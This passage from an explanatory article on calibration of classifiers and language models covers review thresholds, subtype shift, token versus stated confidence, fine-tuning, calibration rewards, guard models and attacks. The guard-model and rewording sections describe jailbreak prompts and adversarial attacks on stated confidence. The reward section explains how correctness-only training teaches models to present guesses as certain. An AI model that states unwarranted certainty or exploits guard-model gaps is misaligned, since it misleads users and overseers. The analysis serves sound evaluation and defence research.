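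Calibration does matter if the price of a check falls to \$8. The threshold rises to 0.96, so C sends all 1,000 predictions to a person at a cost of \$8,000, while B's total cost falls to \$3,200. A fixed threshold therefore needs good separation and calibration accurate enough near the threshold to put each prediction on the correct side. An engineer with labelled data can correct C by moving the threshold to the confidence at which C's accuracy reaches 96%.

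If the hospital's staff can check only 200 cases a day, they check the 200 least confident predictions, so only the ranking matters. This catches 92 of the 100 errors for B and C, and about 20 for A, where the choice is arbitrary. Temperature scaling has almost no effect on which cases the staff see, even if it removes every high-confidence error from the count. The best training method can also depend on how many cases the staff can check, as mixup's results showed.

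Calibration matters most when a decision depends on harms that vary from person to person. Suppose a classifier estimates the chance that a mole is a melanoma, and a doctor recommends a biopsy when the expected harm of missing a melanoma exceeds the harm of the biopsy. If missing a melanoma would harm a patient 20 times as much as a biopsy, the doctor should recommend one when the chance is above 5%. For a frail patient with a ratio of 8, the threshold is 12.5%. If the classifier reports 4% when the true chance is 10%, the first patient misses a biopsy they should have had. Adjusting a single threshold for everyone can't fix this, because the right threshold differs between patients. The melanoma probability has to be accurate over the whole range, even when the predicted class is "benign". An expected calibration error (ECE) computed from the predicted class alone doesn't test this.

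Having fewer high-confidence errors directly helps only a system that uses a fixed confidence threshold. Even then, the reduction may come with many more checks.

### When the inputs change

All three kinds of decision assume that confidence still indicates how likely the classifier is to be correct once it is in use. It may not. A 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that calibration methods generally perform worse under distribution shift.

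Separation also gets worse on corrupted images. The ordinary ResNet-110's average AUROC was 0.901 on clean images but 0.799 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Training with both flat-minima methods raised the score on corrupted images to 0.852, still below the ordinary model's score on clean images.

Corruption at least leaves visible signs. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, studied a shift that doesn't: new varieties of familiar classes. They trained networks to recognize broad categories, such as "dog" or "big cat", from some of the subtypes in each category, then tested them on other subtypes. A wildlife classifier meets this situation whenever it sees a species that was missing from its training data. The table gives results for a ResNet-50:

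| Images | Subtypes | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 ImageNet categories | Seen | 91.0% | 93.4% | 2.5% | 0.931 |
| | Unseen | 60.7% | 82.3% | 21.7% | 0.783 |
| 17 kinds of animal | Seen | 89.2% | 93.4% | 4.5% | 0.928 |
| | Unseen | 56.8% | 84.4% | 27.6% | 0.748 |
| 25 orders of living things | Seen | 76.2% | 86.6% | 10.3% | 0.895 |
| | Unseen | 63.6% | 82.9% | 19.3% | 0.846 |

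On the ImageNet categories, accuracy fell by 30 points and confidence by 11. AURC rose from 0.011 to 0.196. At 60.7% accuracy, a perfect ranking would still have an AURC of 0.090, so roughly half of the rise comes from the additional errors and the rest from poorer separation of correct and incorrect predictions.

To test whether any loss of accuracy has this effect, Su and colleagues corrupted images of seen subtypes until the network lost as much accuracy as it did on the unseen ones. Averaged over four datasets, confidence fell by 17.3 points on the corrupted images and by 9.9 on the unseen subtypes. The network was overconfident in both cases, but much more so on the unseen subtypes, whose images looked normal. The comparison used only one network design, and on the dataset of living things only three kinds of corruption were mild enough to match the accuracy loss on unseen subtypes.

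Calibrating the network on seen subtypes only partly corrected its confidence on unseen ones. Temperature scaling reduced ECE on unseen subtypes from 21.7% to 17.8% for the ImageNet categories and from 19.3% to 8.3% for the orders of living things. A temperature fitted to the unseen subtypes would have reduced their ECE to between 2% and 5%, but it would have made the network badly underconfident on the seen ones, with an ECE of about 10%. Using a different temperature for each group would require knowing which images show a new subtype, and confidence doesn't identify those images well. On the three datasets derived from ImageNet, a confidence threshold that flagged 5% of images of seen subtypes caught only 12% to 16% of images of unseen ones.

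The failures were mostly in categories with few subtypes in the training data. The network was trained on 117 kinds of dog, and it correctly classified 96.0% of images of new kinds, with an ECE of 2.2%. It was trained on only three kinds of big cat. For new kinds, its accuracy was 5.3% and its ECE was 80.6%, which implies a mean confidence of about 86%. The categories included both "cat" and "big cat", so some of these errors may be less serious than they look, but a confidence threshold would have caught few of them.

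More varied training data helped. When Su and colleagues raised the number of subtypes per category from one to four without adding images, accuracy on unseen subtypes rose from 26.1% to 45.8%, and ECE on those subtypes fell from 32.5% to 25.8%. An engineer who finds that a classifier confidently mislabels one species of big cat should therefore collect images of several other species as well as more of that one.

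Pretraining also helped. ECE was 12.8 points higher on unseen than on seen subtypes for a network pretrained on ImageNet's fine-grained classes, and 19.2 points higher for the network trained from scratch. Su and colleagues didn't test large vision-language models, which were trained on far more varied images and may have fewer gaps of this kind. Most of their results come from a single training run, although a second run gave similar gaps.

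## Do these findings hold for language models used as classifiers?

Most of the findings also hold for language models. But a language model can produce several confidence estimates for the same answer, and one can be informative while another is worthless. Whether fine-tuning appears to help or harm calibration therefore depends partly on which estimate a study measures.

### Three kinds of confidence

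A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. To use it as a classifier, an engineer asks something like "Is this message safe or unsafe?" and compares the logits of the two label tokens at the point where the answer begins:

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_\text{unsafe}}}{e^{z_\text{safe}} + e^{z_\text{unsafe}}}$$

This formula leaves out every other token. If the model gives 6% to "unsafe", 2% to "safe" and 92% to openings such as "The" or "I", the confidence is 0.75, even though the model would start with one of the labels only 8% of the time. The model can also split probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "unsafe" and "harmful", which lowers the probability of "unsafe".

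Engineers can instead prompt the model to write its confidence as a percentage. This works even when the provider hides the logits, but the model generates the percentage like any other text, and ordinary training does little to make answers marked "90%" right 90% of the time. In the contract-law test described earlier, Meta AI's confidence was high for every verdict it got wrong.

A third option is to ask the model the same question several times with random sampling and count how many answers agree. This requires several runs, and it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

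If the model answers immediately, agreement over many samples approaches the token probability. The two can differ greatly if the model reasons before it answers. For a question $x$, a label $y$ and a piece of reasoning $r$,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

Agreement among samples estimates the left side, while the token probability after one piece of reasoning is only $p(y \mid x, r)$. Suppose seven of ten samples conclude that a message is unsafe, three conclude that it is safe, and each conclusion makes the matching label 99% likely. The token probability of the matching label is then 0.99 in every sample, but the agreement is only 0.7.

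Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured two of these confidences on the same answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to reason about HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. It answered 63.0% correctly. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores it would get by writing "100%" every time. The token probability of its answers had a similar ECE, 0.36, but an AUROC of 0.72. Nearly all the probabilities must have been close to 1, but the small differences between them helped to identify the errors. Rescaling them on held-out questions might have produced a useful confidence, but the researchers compared them unscaled.

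Token probabilities don't always rank answers this well. *VERDICT* (P M, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of only 0.40 and 0.51 on two unfamiliar kinds of document for a vision-language model fine-tuned to locate information in documents.

### Fine-tuning in both directions

In November 2026, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, found that fine-tuning almost eliminated calibration error. Their models predicted whether a reader of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, given between 3 and 72 of that reader's earlier reactions. They fine-tuned two sizes of Ministral 3 on 57,185 such cases and tested them on 13,759 cases from other readers. Confidence was the token probability of "1" (like) or "0" (dislike). The mean confidences in the table follow from the other columns:

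| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Confidence when right | Confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, original | 49.1% | 65.6% | 16.5% | 66.3% | 64.8% |
| 3B, fine-tuned | 70.9% | 70.5% | 0.9% | 73.0% | 64.3% |
| 8B, original | 53.6% | 73.6% | 20.0% | 74.9% | 72.0% |
| 8B, fine-tuned | 75.8% | 75.3% | 0.6% | 78.3% | 66.2% |

Mean confidence rose slightly in both models. The calibration error fell to near zero because accuracy rose by 22 points, to about the level of mean confidence. Confidence on errors fell by six points in the larger model and hardly changed in the smaller one, so an ECE near zero is again a poor guide to how confident a model is in its remaining errors.

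The fine-tuned model's Brier score was 0.16, which temperature scaling could not have matched. Temperature scaling doesn't change a model's answers, and the original 8B model's answers were right only 53.6% of the time. Even with perfect calibration, that accuracy implies a Brier score of at least 0.23.

Six months earlier, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite effect in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on facts about 200 fictional authors, then tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model output its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Accuracy on questions about the fictional authors rose from 53.5% to 83.5%, but the Brier score on TruthfulQA worsened by 14.7 points, on a scale where 100 is worst.

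Much of that change could come from lost accuracy, since the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA also fell by 13.9 percentage points. When an answer with confidence $c$ goes from right to wrong, its squared error rises by $c^2 - (1-c)^2 = 2c - 1$, which is 0.8 at a confidence of 0.9. If the model's stated confidence were about 90% throughout, lost accuracy alone would account for about 11 of the 14.7 points.

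A gentler method of fine-tuning gives better evidence that the stated confidences themselves changed. Prashant and colleagues' method, FINCH, makes the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the current loss, so a batch with four times the loss gets half the learning rate. With FINCH, the model learned the author facts almost as well (83.3%) and lost only 2.6 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA. Its Brier score still got worse by 9.1 points, and under the same assumption, the lost accuracy would explain about two of those points.

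The two studies measured different things, so their results don't conflict. Schwager and colleagues tested the task they had trained on, using the token probabilities that the training loss acts on directly. Prashant and colleagues tested a different task, using the model's stated percentages, whose accuracy was not a target of the training on author facts. Because the studies differ in both the task and the kind of confidence, we can't tell which difference matters more. An engineer who fine-tunes a model for one narrow job and reads its label probabilities has reason for optimism, but the same model's stated confidence may no longer be reliable on other tasks.

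### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, often with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 on average, while declining to answer earns nothing, so the model learns to guess. The reward also doesn't depend on any confidence the model states, so presenting a guess as certain doesn't change what it earns.

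Damani and colleagues add a penalty based on the Brier score. If the model gives an answer with stated confidence $q$, and $r$ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the reward is

$$R = r - (q - r)^2$$

A right answer at 95% confidence receives a reward of 0.9975, and a wrong one receives −0.9025. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, where it is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

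The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier penalty, because with the penalty alone a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) uses such a reward as one of its baselines. Replacing the Brier score with log loss would fail too, because log loss can outweigh the reward for being right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, stated at 30% confidence, would receive an average reward of 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, which is worse than the zero a model would get for a certainly wrong answer at 0% confidence.

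The table compares this method, called RLCR, with ordinary training on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues removed some of the relevant paragraphs from many of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The last three columns are averages over six other sets of questions:

| Training and confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other tasks: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
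|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

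Rewarding only correctness lowered ECE on HotpotQA, but only because accuracy rose. Mean stated confidence rose from about 93% to nearly 100%, and 37% of all answers were wrong, so almost all of those were high-confidence errors. On the other tasks, accuracy hardly changed and ECE got worse.

RLCR lowered ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03 and reduced accuracy by about one point. It also raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.50 to 0.69, which means the model became better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, rather than just lowering its confidence on every answer. The reward mattered far more than the instructions. Telling the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without that analysis reached 0.09.

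The gains were smaller elsewhere. On unfamiliar tasks, the ECE was still high at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. In a second experiment, on mathematics, RLCR and a separately trained classifier had the same ECE of 0.10, but the classifier was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.78 versus 0.67). A short round of supervised training before RLCR closed that gap but lowered accuracy on other tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%. A later variant, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the same reward for the final answer and also uses confidence stated during the reasoning.

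### Models that screen for harmful content

Guard models are language models that classify a user's prompt, or another model's response, as safe or unsafe. They can confidently miss harmful content and let it through, or block a legitimate request by mistake. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets, measuring confidence by the probabilities the models assigned to the label tokens. (This Liu did not write either of the earlier Liu studies.) The models are now old, but the study shows several ways such classifiers go wrong.

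The models' average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% for screening prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% for screening responses. Several models made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature to one small dataset and applied it to the others, which lowered the average ECE on prompts by at most 2.2 percentage points. This test is hard for temperature scaling but realistic, since operators rarely have labelled examples of the prompts they will receive.

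Some of the errors came from shortcuts. When the response was blank, Llama-Guard3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% if the user's prompt was harmless and 16% if it was harmful. It was evidently classifying the prompt, although its task was to classify the response.

Jailbreak prompts, which people design to get past a model's safety training, seem to have made WildGuard underconfident. On these prompts, it had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that get flagged, and a score that high means that at most 13.4% of the classifications were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the error rate, so if both figures are right, at least 21 of the 35 points of ECE come from correct classifications made with too little confidence.

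Correcting a guard model's bias toward "safe" can replace misses with false alarms. Given a blank prompt, WildGuard assigns "safe" a probability of 99.5%. Contextual calibration treats this as bias, so it divides each label's probability by its value on the blank prompt and rescales the results to sum to one. An "unsafe" probability of 1% then becomes 67%, and the system blocks the prompt. The correction cut WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 0.1% on a set of harmful requests but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which includes harmless text. We would expect this pattern if the corrected model flagged nearly everything, although ECE alone can't confirm that it did.

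Adversarial training could cause the same shift. Suppose 10% of the prompts framed as fiction are harmful, and an engineer retrains a guard model on the harmful ones it missed, giving them twenty times the usual weight. The weighting formula from the section on retraining then gives 2 / (2 + 0.9) = 0.69 as the best probability of "unsafe" for such prompts. The model would flag all of them, and nine in ten flags would be false alarms. Adding harmless fiction prompts in their natural proportion would prevent this.

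This is a prediction from a simple model, and Liu and colleagues didn't compare guard models with and without adversarial training. The shift may not be inevitable, since Ziegler and colleagues' injury classifier blocked about as many harmless sentences after retraining as before. Tests of a retrained guard model should report misses and false alarms separately, because ECE combines them.

### Rewording the question

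An attacker can change a language model's stated confidence without access to its logits. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, searched automatically for small changes to a question that kept its meaning but lowered the stated confidence. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, both well behind current models. The attacks lowered average confidence by up to 30%, and most of the defenses they tried failed or made things worse.

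The changed answers are more worrying than the drops in stated confidence. With GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, one attack lowered stated confidence on only 9% of questions but changed 22% of the answers that had been right and 51% of those that had been wrong. More than half of the changed answers therefore came with no drop in confidence, which made stated confidence a poor indicator of whether an answer depended on the wording.

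Averaging over several sampled answers didn't help, and in the same test it increased the share of questions with lowered confidence from 9% to 54%. Some of that increase may be chance, because sampled confidence varies from run to run and repeated attempts will eventually produce a lower value. Obadinma and Zhu also searched only for attacks that lowered confidence. An attack that made wrong answers sound more certain would test high-confidence errors more directly, as the attacks that raised confidence did for image classifiers.

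### Matching uncertainty to sensitivity

If an answer changes when someone rewords the question, the model should have been unsure of it. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose to measure and train for this directly. Their score for an input $x$ is

$$\text{SUA}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[D\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x')\bigr)\bigr] - \lambda H(x)$$

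The first term is the average change in the output probabilities over reworded versions $x'$. The second is a constant $\lambda$ times the entropy $H$ of the original output, which is zero when the model is certain and largest when all answers are equally likely. A high score means the output changes a lot even though the model looks certain. Training penalizes both positive scores and the changes in output. In use, the system declines to answer when the score exceeds a threshold.

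The idea resembles Qin and colleagues' finding that image classifiers are most overconfident on easily attacked images. The evidence for this version is weak. Hiremath and Hiremath report better calibration and error detection on three tasks, but they don't name the model or the datasets. In their results, ordinary adversarial training raised ECE on all three tasks, for example from 0.142 to 0.157 on question answering. That agrees with most of the image results, but the missing details weaken this evidence too. Their proof that the score limits the risk from the worst rewording is also flawed. It replaces the largest change in output with the average change, which is smaller, so the upper limit no longer holds.

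The rule for declining to answer also has a gap. If a model gives three labels equal probability however the question is worded, its entropy is 1.10 and its sensitivity is zero. The score is then strongly negative, so the system guesses instead of declining. Hiremath and Hiremath recommend adding a separate limit on entropy, which would catch this case. Neither rule would catch a model that gives the same wrong answer with near certainty under every wording, because its sensitivity and entropy are both close to zero.
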